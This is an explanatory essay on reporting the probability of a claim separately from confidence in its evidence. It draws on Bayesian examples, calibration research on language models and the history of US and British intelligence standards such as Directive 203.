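# Reporting Likelihood and Confidence in the Evidence Separately When AI Systems State Uncertainty

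## Two questions about any estimate: how probable, and on what evidence

A statement of uncertainty can include both how probable a claim is and how good the evidence for that probability is. Intelligence agencies report the two on separate scales. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually give a single number or hedging phrase, and readers cannot tell from that how much evidence supports the estimate.

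Two estimates can give the same probability but rest on very different evidence. A technician who has tossed a coin several thousand times and seen heads on close to half the tosses puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 50 per cent. A forecaster who knows nothing about the two candidates for mayor in a distant town also gives each a 50 per cent chance, because she has no reason to favour either. One good poll would change her estimate a lot, while ten more tosses would hardly change the technician's. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018) that in an election, an analyst's 50 per cent may come from a rigorous study that found a level race or from no study at all.

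The terms for these two questions come from intelligence work. *Probability* (agencies call it likelihood) is how likely a claim is to be true, from 0 to 100 per cent. *Analytic confidence* is a rating, usually low, moderate or high, of how sound the basis for that probability is. An American directive on analytic standards asks analysts to keep the two separate, and they can vary independently. Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of a shuffled deck of cards. The next card has a one in two chance of being black, a one in four chance of being a diamond and a one in thirteen chance of being an ace, and all three estimates have an equally firm basis. They also describe a doctor who tells a patient that she very probably does not have a rare disease. The doctor may know only that few people have it, or may have run many tests on this patient. The probability can be much the same in both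 cases, but the doctor can support it with evidence about the patient herself only after running the tests.

### Two coins with the same average

An election happens only once, so to make the difference mathematically exact, we can replace the mayoral race with another coin that somebody has barely tossed. We assume each coin has a fixed chance of heads, p, which nobody knows for certain. A forecaster can represent their beliefs about p as a curve over the values from 0 to 1, higher where p seems more plausible, with a total area of 1 underneath. The Beta distributions are a convenient family of such curves. Two parameters, a and b, determine the shape, with the height at p proportional to p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1).

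Beta(1,1) is flat, and suits someone who finds every value of p, the chance of heads, equally plausible. Each head adds 1 to a, and each tail adds 1 to b. A head has probability p, so observing one multiplies the height of the curve at every point by p, which raises the exponent of p in the formula by one. Someone who starts flat and sees one head and one tail arrives at Beta(2,2). After 49 of each, the curve is Beta(50,50). The mean of a Beta distribution is a/(a+b), which is also the probability the forecaster should give to heads on the next toss.

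| | Barely tested coin | Well-tested coin |
|---|---|---|
| Curve | Beta(2,2) | Beta(50,50) |
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Middle 95 per cent of the curve | 0.09 to 0.91 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Curve after five heads in a row | Beta(7,2) | Beta(55,50) |
| New mean | 7/9, or 0.78 | 55/105, or 0.52 |

Before the five heads, anyone who asked only for the probability of heads would have heard 0.50 about both coins. The same five tosses then push one estimate up by 28 percentage points and the other by 2. (A question about two tosses would have separated the coins earlier. The probability of two heads running is 0.30 for the barely tested coin and about 0.25 for the well-tested one, because a first head is itself real news about a coin with so short a record.)

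Uncertainty about what is true, such as whether the coin will land heads, is called *first-order uncertainty*. The width of the curve shows *second-order uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about which probability to assign. Friedman and Zeckhauser describe it as the analyst's belief about the chances that the right estimate is 0 per cent, 1 per cent, and so on up to 100. Other formalisms replace the curve with a set of admissible probabilities, called a credal set.

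A narrow curve does not guarantee good evidence. A forecaster could hold a Beta(50,50) distribution for the chance of heads on a coin nobody has ever tossed, from conviction alone. So second-order uncertainty describes the forecaster's state of mind, while analytic confidence is supposed to rate the grounds for it.

### What calibration leaves out

Much of the research on uncertainty in language models is about *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that answers assigned a probability of 0.45 should be right about 45 times in 100. Calibration is a property of a set of estimates, and a forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little.

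Suppose half the coins in a drawer land heads 90 per cent of the time and the other half 10 per cent. Someone who cannot tell them apart gives every coin a 50 per cent chance of heads, and is perfectly calibrated because half of all tosses land heads. Someone who can tell them apart gives 90 or 10 per cent, and is also perfectly calibrated. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about trained predictors: a calibrated one may output 50 per cent because it has learned that a coin is fair, or because it lumps together coins with opposite biases. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that even a predictor that gives the overall base rate for every case is calibrated, although it ignores everything particular to the case. The paper uses simulated worlds of loan defaults, peer reviews and leaked secrets, in which the exact probability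 of each outcome can be computed. This is not possible with real data, because each case has only one outcome, which does not reveal how probable it was.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for forecasts in 1950, measures part of what calibration misses. It is the squared difference between the stated probability, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A forecaster who gives a claim 0.8 scores 0.04 if it is true and 0.64 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and a batch of forecasts is scored by the average. The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Someone who believes 0.8 expects to score 0.16 by reporting 0.8 and 0.20 by rounding up to 1.

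In the example of the drawer of coins, the person who recognises the coins averages 0.09 and the person who does not averages 0.25, so knowledge does improve the score. But the score cannot show how good the evidence behind a single estimate is. An estimate of 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, so the technician and the mayoral forecaster get the same score.

Language models differ in how well they answer even the one question these tools address. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. A model that guessed at random among the four options and gave each guess a probability of 25 per cent would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). The best two models scored 0.103, and five did worse than guessing this way would.

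The gap is wider on harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra attempt 100 open conjectures in geometry. Its average stated chance of resolving one was 0.617, the observed rate was 0.103, and the Brier score was 0.351. The attempts had no fixed budget of effort, so the observed rate is not a pure measure of ability. If the model had stated 0.103 every time, it would have had a better Brier score, about 0.09, without distinguishing easier conjectures from harder ones. Its actual estimates did partly distinguish them. When a resolved conjecture was paired with an unresolved one, the resolved one had received the higher estimate in about 71 per cent of pairings.

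### What a model's "confidence" measures

Machine-learning papers call these figures "confidence", a word that causes confusion. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a model's estimate that its answer is correct. That is a probability, so a plainer name is the *stated probability of being correct*. A model that writes "confidence: 90%" has stated how probable its answer is, but not what evidence supports it. Suppose a model gives 70% to one claim it has checked against three documents and 70% to another it has reconstructed from a vague trace in its training data. If seven in ten claims of each kind are right, the model is perfectly calibrated on both, but its user can't tell from the figures which claim has documents behind it.

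Researchers obtain such a figure in three ways, and each measures something slightly different.

The simplest way to get a confidence rating from a model is to ask it to write a number. Kumaran and colleagues examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to find out what that number reflects. A signal for the rating forms at the line break just after the answer, before the model has to give the rating. When they copied that signal from a low-rated answer into the processing of a high-rated one, the written rating fell. The signal also explained variation in the ratings that the probabilities of the answer's words did not, so the number seems to reflect the model's assessment of how well the answer fits the question.

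The confidence a model states can change with the prompt, even when the evidence stays the same. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models judge whether texts were faithful to their sources. Adding a warning about past overconfidence and asking for reasoning before the verdict cut the calibration error of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 from 8.9 to 3.8 per cent.

Measuring agreement among repeated answers doesn't require the model to assess itself. A researcher asks the model the same question, say, twenty times and counts how often it gives the same answer, preferably grouping answers by meaning so that "1912" and "in the year 1912" count as one. If 17 of the 20 answers agree, the figure is 85 per cent. This measures how consistently the model gives an answer, and a model that has thoroughly learned a falsehood will repeat it all twenty times.

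The last source is the probabilities the model gives to words. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the answer is a single letter in a multiple-choice test, that letter's probability is a usable estimate of being right. In free text, the probability measures how probable a particular wording is. Johnson and colleagues give the example of asking a model to describe digit 5641 of π. The reply "That is 7" may have a low probability because the model does not know the digit, or because "Sure, it's an odd number" would have been an equally good reply. Outsiders often cannot see these probabilities. Hsiao reports that OpenAI's GPT models still return them, Claude models never have, and Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

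All three routes end in one figure. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue that one figure is not enough for agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps, because an early mistake spreads and a single score at the end comes too late to help. This section concerns a somewhat different gap: none of the three routes would produce a separate statement about the evidence unless somebody asked for one.

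### Chance in the world and gaps in knowledge

Statisticians also divide uncertainty by its source. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from chance in the world and cannot be removed by further information, while *epistemic* uncertainty comes from ignorance, which more information can reduce. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses a fair coin as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, because no amount of extra context or training data will let a model give a better probability for heads than 50 per cent.

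A probability can express ignorance as well as chance, so the distinction between probability and analytic confidence is not the same as the distinction between chance and ignorance. Once somebody has shuffled a deck, the top card is settled, and all the uncertainty about it is ignorance. Yet the one-in-four probability that it is a diamond has about as firm a basis as an estimate can have. Many of the questions people put to chatbots resemble the card. A question about a date or a drug's maximum dose has a right answer, and chance plays no part in it. The probability that a chatbot's answer is correct therefore expresses ignorance, and the grounds for that probability may be good or bad.

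The terms overlap in the literature, however. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) uses "first-order uncertainty" only for randomness in the question that the model cannot reduce, such as an ambiguity that leaves several answers correct, and counts all other uncertainty as second-order. In the usage above, not knowing a plain fact is also first-order uncertainty.

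Researchers dispute whether the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty suits language models at all. Part of the difficulty is older than these models. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the line is clear only within a chosen model of the situation. A coin toss, for example, is not a matter of chance to anyone who knows the coin's full physical state. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, show that the formal definitions contradict one another even in a toy case, where a learner knows that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined by disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, which could not differ more, but close to zero if defined by how many remain. The paper also cites experiments across a range of machine-learning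 methods in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so in practice the two estimates were measuring nearly the same thing.

Conversation also complicates the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. Suppose a user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out but does not name a country. From those words alone, the uncertainty looks irreducible because the question has several right answers, but a chatbot can reduce it by asking which country the user means. Kirchhof and colleagues conclude that the label depends on when the model stops asking, which is a choice and not a fact about the question. They still find the terms useful for deciding what data to train on, provided that researchers define them each time. A rating of analytic confidence can avoid much of this dispute because it concerns the evidence the model has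 when it answers, whether or not another question would have brought in more.

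## How intelligence agencies report the two separately

American intelligence agencies began to standardise their words for probability decades before they tried to do the same for confidence. Most of the reforms followed an estimate that readers had misunderstood or that proved wrong.

### Kent's odds chart

In March 1951 a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment of the American intelligence agencies, described an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year as "a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimates, what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the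 wording, and their figures ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent described the remedy that he and a colleague, Max Foster, had worked out. They first listed eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but their information was too inexact to support such fine distinctions. So they started again from the numbers and settled on five bands: "almost certain" (93 per cent, give or take about 6), "probable" (75 per cent, give or take about 12), "chances about even" (50 per cent, give or take about 10), "probably not" (30 per cent, give or take about 10), and "almost certainly not" (7 per cent, give or take about 5).

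All five bands measure probability, and Kent offered no scale for the quality of evidence. His essay opens with an example where one would have helped. A briefing officer reports that a new airfield is "almost certainly" military, and then that the country that built it will "probably" lengthen the runways. Photographs support the first judgment because every aircraft on the field is military. Kent says the second was made with almost no evidence. The chart shows only that the first judgment is more probable than the second, so a reader can't tell whether "probably" rests on almost no evidence or on a dozen reports.

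Kent reserved the word "possible", with no adjective attached, for something important that was neither certain nor impossible and whose odds analysts could not responsibly estimate. Readers learn from the word that the evidence is too weak to support odds, but they don't get a probability.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision. Their resistance persuaded him to drop the idea of printing the chart in every estimate.

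### The 1976 trial

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, was more willing to use numbers and had printed Kent's table inside the covers of its estimates. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes how the agency went further in January 1976, under pressure from senior readers in the Pentagon. One of them, Anthony Cordesman, had complained that readers too often could not tell how reliable the data were. Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who became DIA's director that May, wondered why analysts could not give percentages as weather forecasters did.

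In selected reports, analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) began giving a percentage for the probability that a judgment was valid and a letter for their confidence in the source material. A meant high confidence, B medium and C low.

DIA then surveyed 750 readers of one series of reports, and 128 replied. A majority liked the percentages, but there was "little enthusiasm" for the letters. In July 1976 DIA dropped the letters and began putting percentages on all the major judgments in that series. This is weak evidence against having a second scale, because only about one reader in six replied and Marchio does not report why the letters failed. The letters also graded only the sources, not the quality of the reasoning based on them.

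The percentages lasted until at least August 1977 and probably for about two more years. Marchio found no definitive explanation in the archives for why they ended, but several officials who had pushed for them had left by then. Some analysts worried that a percentage would make a hunch look more precise than it was. One analyst who wrote such reports at the time blamed insufficient training and a failure to track how often judgments proved right.

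For the next 25 years the agencies used the word "confidence" loosely. A "Confidence Level Table" from 1984, for example, matched expressions of likelihood with ranges of probability, so "confidence" there meant probability. The example comes from a history of the practice by the National Intelligence University (NIU), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) released in 2024. Numbers remained rare in the estimates themselves. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2012) examined 379 declassified estimates written between 1964 and 1994 and found that only 16 expressed probability numerically, even counting phrases such as "close to even".

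### From the Iraq estimate to a common rule

The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction brought the problem to public attention. It listed some of its main judgments under high, moderate or low confidence. One of the high-confidence judgments was that Iraq still had active programmes for missiles and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and was enlarging parts of them. Nobody had defined the levels, so a reader could have taken "high confidence" to mean that the claim was very probable, that the sources were good, or that the analysts felt sure.

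The layout made the doubts easy to discount. By Friedman and Zeckhauser's count, the estimate's summary opened with 42 paragraphs supporting the main view, followed by a two-paragraph box for the dissent about Iraq's nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear weapons programme.

The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created ODNI to coordinate the agencies and required it to make somebody responsible for the integrity of analysis. The act also called for checks on whether reports "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments". The Belfer Center (2024), a research centre at Harvard, traces the agencies' common analytic standards to this law.

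From 2005, the National Intelligence Council included a box in its national estimates that explained its terms. In the version that Marchio reproduces, high confidence generally means that the information is of high quality, or that the nature of the question allows a solid judgment. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources but lacks the quality or corroboration for a higher rating. Low confidence means that the information is questionable or fragmentary, or that there are serious concerns about the sources. The Council also warns in the box that a high-confidence judgment can be wrong.

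Only the council had to follow these definitions. The first version of Intelligence Community Directive 203, the rule on analytic standards for all the agencies, followed in June 2007. It required analysts to state their level of confidence and explain the basis for it, but did not define the levels. According to the NIU paper, every agency gave most weight to the quality of sources. Some also considered how many assumptions a judgment needed, how hard the question was, or whether somebody might be deceiving them. The same rating could therefore mean different things in reports from different agencies.

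Analysts did not always follow the definitions, even when their own report included them. The 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme explained the difference between likelihood and confidence in its opening pages. Friedman and Zeckhauser found that its key judgments nonetheless used "confidence" 19 times to express how probable something was, and never gave both a probability and a confidence level for the same judgment. Wheaton's 2008 blog post *Looking at the Fine Print* highlights one example, in which the agencies judged "with high confidence" that Iran "will not be technically capable" of making the plutonium for a bomb until roughly 2015. Taken literally, "will not" expresses certainty about the future. If the analysts meant something weaker, readers cannot tell whether they put Iran's chances at 2 per cent or at 20.

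After senior readers complained, Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, issued new guidance in 2013. It described analytic confidence as the degree of conviction in a judgment, which mainly reflects trust in the sources. Cardillo ordered the National Intelligence Council and contributors to the President's Daily Brief to put likelihood and confidence in separate statements. In January 2015, a revised Directive 203 extended this requirement to all the intelligence agencies.

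### What Directive 203 requires

Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), the formal title of the directive, analysts who put a probability into words must use one of two sets of terms:

| Probability | First set of terms | Second set of terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
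| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

The directive strongly encourages analysts to use only one set of terms, and a report that mixes the two sets must include a disclaimer that paired terms mean the same thing. Adjacent bands share an endpoint, so an analyst who estimates exactly 20 per cent could write either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The scale has no terms for 0 or 100 per cent.

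The directive has no such table for confidence. It allows analysts to base confidence on "the logic and evidentiary base that underpin" a judgment, including the quantity and quality of the source material, and on their understanding of the topic. It mentions "high confidence" as an example but does not define high, moderate or low confidence, and it does not require analysts to use levels. They must, however, explain the sources of uncertainty, such as gaps in their knowledge or the age of the information, and how far a judgment depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should also name developments that would make them more or less certain.

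The rule about sentences applies to any report that does use a confidence level. Its authors must not combine that level with a degree of likelihood for an event or development in the same sentence. An invented example shows the problem:

> We have low confidence that the plant is likely to reopen by June.

Someone reading quickly could conclude that the plant will probably stay shut, when the analysts think there is a 55 to 80 per cent chance that it will reopen. A version that complies would be:

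> The plant is likely to reopen by June. We have low confidence in this judgment because it rests on one source, who last visited the site in January.

The first sentence is about the plant and the second is about the analysts' grounds for their judgment. Stating the reason after "because" arguably helps the reader more than splitting the statement into two sentences. Readers can see from it that a recent photograph of the site might settle the matter, which they couldn't learn from "low confidence" alone.

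### Four options for confidence levels

The NIU paper covers developments up to April 2019, although ODNI did not release it until June 2024. It concludes that the 2015 directive had not ended the confusion. Agencies were still issuing new or revised guidance on the levels in late 2018, and analysts seemed to default to "moderate" in most of their reports, in which case readers learned very little from the rating. One analyst had suggested in an internal online discussion that colleagues were trying to "communicate on one scale concepts that require at least two scales".

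The paper expresses doubt that the two scales can be fully independent, because the same factors affect both. It also calls a judgment of "almost certainly" with low confidence nonsensical, a view that is disputed. Its evidence comes from official guidance, internal discussions and readers' complaints. It includes no count of ratings, so the default to "moderate" is an impression rather than a measurement.

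The authors set out four options. To *reinforce* the confidence levels, the agencies would keep them and agree on common definitions after a trial, which they could abandon if it failed. This would work only if the underlying idea was sound, and the authors suspected it was not. To *refine* the levels, the agencies would rebuild that idea. Confidence levels come from statistics, where statisticians use formulas to calculate confidence from data. Analysts borrowed the label without the formulas, so they would have to show how their information leads to one rating and not another. The agencies could also *replace* the levels with another way of measuring and conveying uncertainty, or *do nothing*. The authors did not choose an option and asked readers to respond to a survey.

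### The rule since 2015, and AI-assisted analysis

ODNI has made two technical amendments to the 2015 directive, neither of which concerns the rules on uncertainty. One gave ODNI's analytic ombuds, the official who hears complaints about bias or political pressure in analysis, a leading role among the agencies' ombuds. The other requires annual training in the standards.

The directive also appears not to have been replaced in 2025 or 2026. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, the official list, still includes it. That list must be fairly recent, because it omits a directive that ODNI withdrew in January 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' list, also titled *Intelligence Community Directives*, shows no newer version of Directive 203 either, but it omits the known amendments, so it could easily miss another small change.

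The intelligence agencies that follow the directive are being overhauled. In *Citing the 'Deep State,' Trump overhauls the intelligence community*, Myre (2026) reports that critics accuse the president of dismantling much of what the agencies built after the September 2001 attacks. *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, treats the overhaul as a chance to rethink how analysts express probability.

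ODNI's separate directive on AI, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505, requires the agencies to design and deploy AI so that staff can follow the analytic standards, including Directive 203 and the companion rule on citing sources. Staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI, and must be able to challenge and reject a system's recommendations. When AI has produced or substantially influenced data, the agency must tell the recipients, for instance with a watermark, unless secrecy or security prevents it.

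The policy section of Directive 505 sets no format for a system's own statements of likelihood or confidence. An analyst who receives "80 per cent" from a language model must therefore work out what the figure measures and how sound its basis is before using Directive 203's terms or a confidence level. Further rules may follow. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, the former CIA analyst Schlickenmaier proposes policy changes to adapt intelligence work to generative AI, but the article has no official force.

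### Britain's yardstick

British agencies also use seven bands, which they call the probability yardstick. "Remote chance" covers probabilities up to 5 per cent, "highly unlikely" 10 to 20, "unlikely" 25 to 35 and "realistic possibility" 40 to 50. "Likely" or "probable" covers 55 to 75 per cent, "highly likely" 80 to 90 and "almost certain" 95 and over.

Unlike the American bands, the British ones have gaps between them. An analyst in London whose estimate is 22 per cent has to move it up or down before any term fits. The same word can also cover different ranges in the two countries. A 40 per cent chance is "unlikely" under Directive 203 but a "realistic possibility" on the yardstick. (Kent would have disliked the British term, since it puts an adjective in front of "possibility".)

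Britain also rates analytical confidence separately as high, moderate or low, but its agencies have sometimes stated likelihood and confidence in the same sentence. In October 2018 the British government blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, for a series of cyberattacks. The National Cyber Security Centre had assessed "with high confidence that the GRU was almost certainly responsible". Directive 203 would not have allowed an American agency to write that sentence. It is easy to follow because likelihood and confidence are both high, but such a sentence is harder to follow when a judgment is probable and the evidence is poor.

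### Two low-confidence judgments in public

The CIA published such a judgment about the origin of the COVID-19 pandemic in January 2025. After years of declining to choose between the explanations, it assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin was "more likely" than a natural one, and added that both remained plausible. The CIA put a confidence level and a comparison of likelihoods in one sentence, which may break the directive's rule. It also used none of the seven terms, so readers could not tell whether it put the chance of a research-related origin just above half or much higher.

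The Associated Press's headline included the CIA's low confidence, while the *New York Times*'s headline reported only that the CIA now favoured the laboratory-leak theory. Other agencies' ratings show that the CIA's conclusion could settle little. The FBI had favoured a laboratory origin with moderate confidence and the Department of Energy with low confidence, while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council had leaned towards a natural origin, also with low confidence. The agencies had examined much the same evidence, which was too thin to rule out either view.

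A low confidence rating can be used to dismiss the judgment it accompanies, as happened in June 2025. On 22 June American forces struck three nuclear sites in Iran, and President Trump announced that they had obliterated the country's main enrichment facilities. Two days later CNN reported that, according to an early DIA assessment, the strikes had set Iran's nuclear programme back by only a few months. DIA called the assessment preliminary and low-confidence, and pointed out that nobody had yet been able to inspect the sites. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth cited the low confidence when he dismissed the report. CIA director John Ratcliffe said on 25 June that credible intelligence showed severe damage, and that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities.

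Hegseth was right that such an early assessment might change. But low confidence in an estimate of months means that new evidence could shift it in either direction, and does not alone support an estimate of years. Ratcliffe's claim needed its own evidence, which he said the CIA had. Press accounts of the DIA assessment did not include a probability for a setback of only months, so the public could not tell how likely DIA's analysts thought a longer one was.

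## What a confidence rating measures

An analyst who gives a judgment "low confidence" might mean that she has little evidence about the case, that her colleagues disagree, or that next week's satellite images could change her mind. Friedman and Zeckhauser call these reliability of available evidence, range of reasonable opinion, and responsiveness to new information. They argue that the three are different and that agencies lose information by combining them into one rating.

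Official definitions mention other factors, such as the number of sources. Friedman and Zeckhauser object that the number of sources is only a proxy for something more basic, since one decisive source can be enough, just as one credible eyewitness can justify a conviction. Their three components follow the steps of Bayesian reasoning, in which a person starts with a prior belief and revises it as evidence arrives. Reliability concerns how much the current estimate still depends on the prior, range concerns how uncertain the estimate is now, and responsiveness concerns how it may change with new evidence.

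In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (2014), Friedman and Zeckhauser recommended a simpler approach, with one point estimate and one assessment of responsiveness. They thought that confidence in the traditional sense, which describes an estimate's "information content", should have little influence on decisions. By 2018 they had also given evidence and disagreement a role, mainly in determining whether a leader can justify acting.

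### Evidence, disagreement and room to change

*Reliability of available evidence* is the extent to which a judgment reflects knowledge of the particular case rather than prior assumptions. Friedman and Zeckhauser would quantify it by comparing the analyst's second-order curve with the one she would hold if she had started by giving every hypothesis equal credence.

Two forecasters can hold the same Beta(50,50) distribution over a coin's chance of landing heads. The first started with a flat prior and saw 49 heads and 49 tails, while the second relies on conviction alone. If the second had also started with a flat prior, their distribution would still be flat, because they have seen no tosses. Both forecasters give the same probability, are equally sure of it, and would react identically to the next toss, so they differ only in how reliable their evidence is.

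However, somebody who starts with a flat prior and sees no tosses also gets a difference of zero, which would count as perfectly reliable evidence. A better test might be to try several starting points. With no tosses, people who start at 10 and 90 per cent stay there. If they hold those views as Beta(1,9) and Beta(9,1), the same 98 tosses bring them to 46 and 54 per cent.

*Range of reasonable opinion* is the spread of views that the analyst considers plausible, which the width of her second-order curve can represent. Suppose engineers run five flood models for each of two river towns, with equally good data, and the average risk is 30 per cent for both. The estimates range from 28 to 32 per cent for one town and from 10 to 50 per cent for the other. If nobody plans further work on either, the two assessments differ only in this range. Friedman and Zeckhauser's examples include climate projections,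 where rigorous simulations still disagree, and the advisers who put the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a Pakistani compound at 60 and at 95 per cent.

*Responsiveness to new information* is how far the analyst expects further work to move her estimate. The less she expects it to move, the more confident she should be in this sense. Friedman and Zeckhauser would quantify it as her uncertainty about the probability she will assign at some future date. That uncertainty depends on how much time and money she will have.

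The barely tested coin shows why resources matter. Today's evidence and Beta(2,2) curve are the same however many tosses are allowed before the bet, but the number of tosses affects how far the estimate can move. If no tosses are allowed, the estimate stays at 50 per cent. One toss will move it to 40 or 60 per cent. With a hundred tosses, the standard deviation of the final estimate (roughly, its typical distance from 50 per cent) is 22 percentage points.

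Responsiveness can give odd results by itself. Friedman and Zeckhauser ask how likely the United States and China are to go to war by 2030. Any answer is speculative, and experts will disagree. But further study would probably not change the answer in time to matter, so responsiveness alone would justify high confidence. A reader who saw only "high confidence" would badly overestimate how much the analyst knew. In survey experiments, Friedman and Zeckhauser found that even untrained forecasters could tell the three components apart.

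### The reactor at al-Kibar

A case from 2007 shows what can happen when analysts use one rating for all of this. American agencies had spent years tracking contacts between Syrian officials and North Korean nuclear specialists. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project in eastern Syria. Satellite images showed a large building at al-Kibar, near the Euphrates, but nobody could tell from them what it was for.

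According to Zenko's *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*, Israeli officials presented dozens of photographs taken inside and outside a building in April 2007. The building looked remarkably like the North Korean reactor at Yongbyon, which had produced plutonium for a bomb. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the building.

After the mistake over Iraq, American officials wanted independent checks, so they set up two "red teams" with opposite instructions. A private analyst who wasn't told where the building was had to show that it was a reactor, and within days he identified it as a North Korean one. A group of CIA analysts had to show that it was something else. They spent a week considering chemical weapons, missiles and even a vanity project of President Bashar al-Assad's, but the best alternative they found was a fake reactor.

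Officials explained their conclusions to reporters the following year, in the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). They had given the president four judgments, each with its own rating:

| Judgment | Confidence | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | Photographs from the ground that matched overhead images |
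| Syria and North Korea had long cooperated on nuclear work | High | A decade of information about visits and purchases |
| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium at the time of the strike, higher later | Its similarity to Yongbyon, and a cargo probably bound for the site |
| The reactor was for a weapons programme | Low | No other plausible use, but no sign of the programme's other parts |

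The last rating puzzled the reporters. The building had no power lines to carry electricity away and was poorly suited to research, so officials could see no use for it except making plutonium for weapons. But they had found no plant for separating the plutonium from spent fuel and no work on a warhead. Asked whether the building was meant for weapons, one official said, "We believe it." Another explained that the rating was not about being "more or less sure" and only showed which judgments had a large body of evidence behind them.

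Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, had told Bush much the same. Friedman and Zeckhauser quote his memoir, in which he recalls saying, "This is part of a Syrian weapons program. Of course it is," and adding that he could give this judgment only low confidence. Bush replied that his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat. Hayden writes that the low rating made this very hard to justify, and Bush declined to strike.

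Zenko reports that Bush told Olmert he could not justify an attack unless US intelligence agencies would say that this was a weapons programme. In a *Bangor Daily News* article, *The intelligence system got it right on Syria* (2011), Hayden, who was the CIA's director, insists that he had said so. If both accounts are right, the confidence rating made a claim that Hayden thought nearly certain largely useless, at least for defending an attack in public.

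The rating probably did not decide the matter alone. Zenko writes that Bush worried most about the risk to American interests from another pre-emptive attack on a Muslim country. Friedman and Zeckhauser add that analysts thought the reactor was years from yielding weapons-grade material, which left time to learn more. That may understate the urgency, because officials wanted to stop the reactor before it started operating, which they believed could happen within weeks or months. The CIA considered sabotage but thought it unlikely to work, so Bush chose diplomatic pressure. Before he could apply it, Israeli jets destroyed the building on 6 September 2007.

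More evidence arrived almost two decades later, when Syria's new government let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, after Assad's fall in 2024. They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, mainly as reactor fuel, according to *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (Murphy, 2026). The agency also confirmed that Syria had made fuel for the reactor. *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (Liechtenstein, 2026) lists a fuel fabrication plant and a storage site among the facilities that Assad's government had hidden.

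IAEA head Rafael Grossi said the design was very efficient at producing material for weapons. But he cautioned that "intentions cannot be judged", according to ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026). These press accounts don't mention a separation plant or warhead work, the evidence Hayden lacked. Anyone who was nearly certain in 2007 cannot become much more certain, but can now document more of the case.

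### Can an almost certain judgment deserve low confidence?

The officials at the 2008 briefing saw no contradiction between near-certainty and low confidence, but National Intelligence University researchers did, in a paper ODNI released in 2024. In their invented example, analysts write that Sylvania "almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" and then give this judgment low confidence. The researchers call that nonsensical, though they accept "probably" with moderate confidence.

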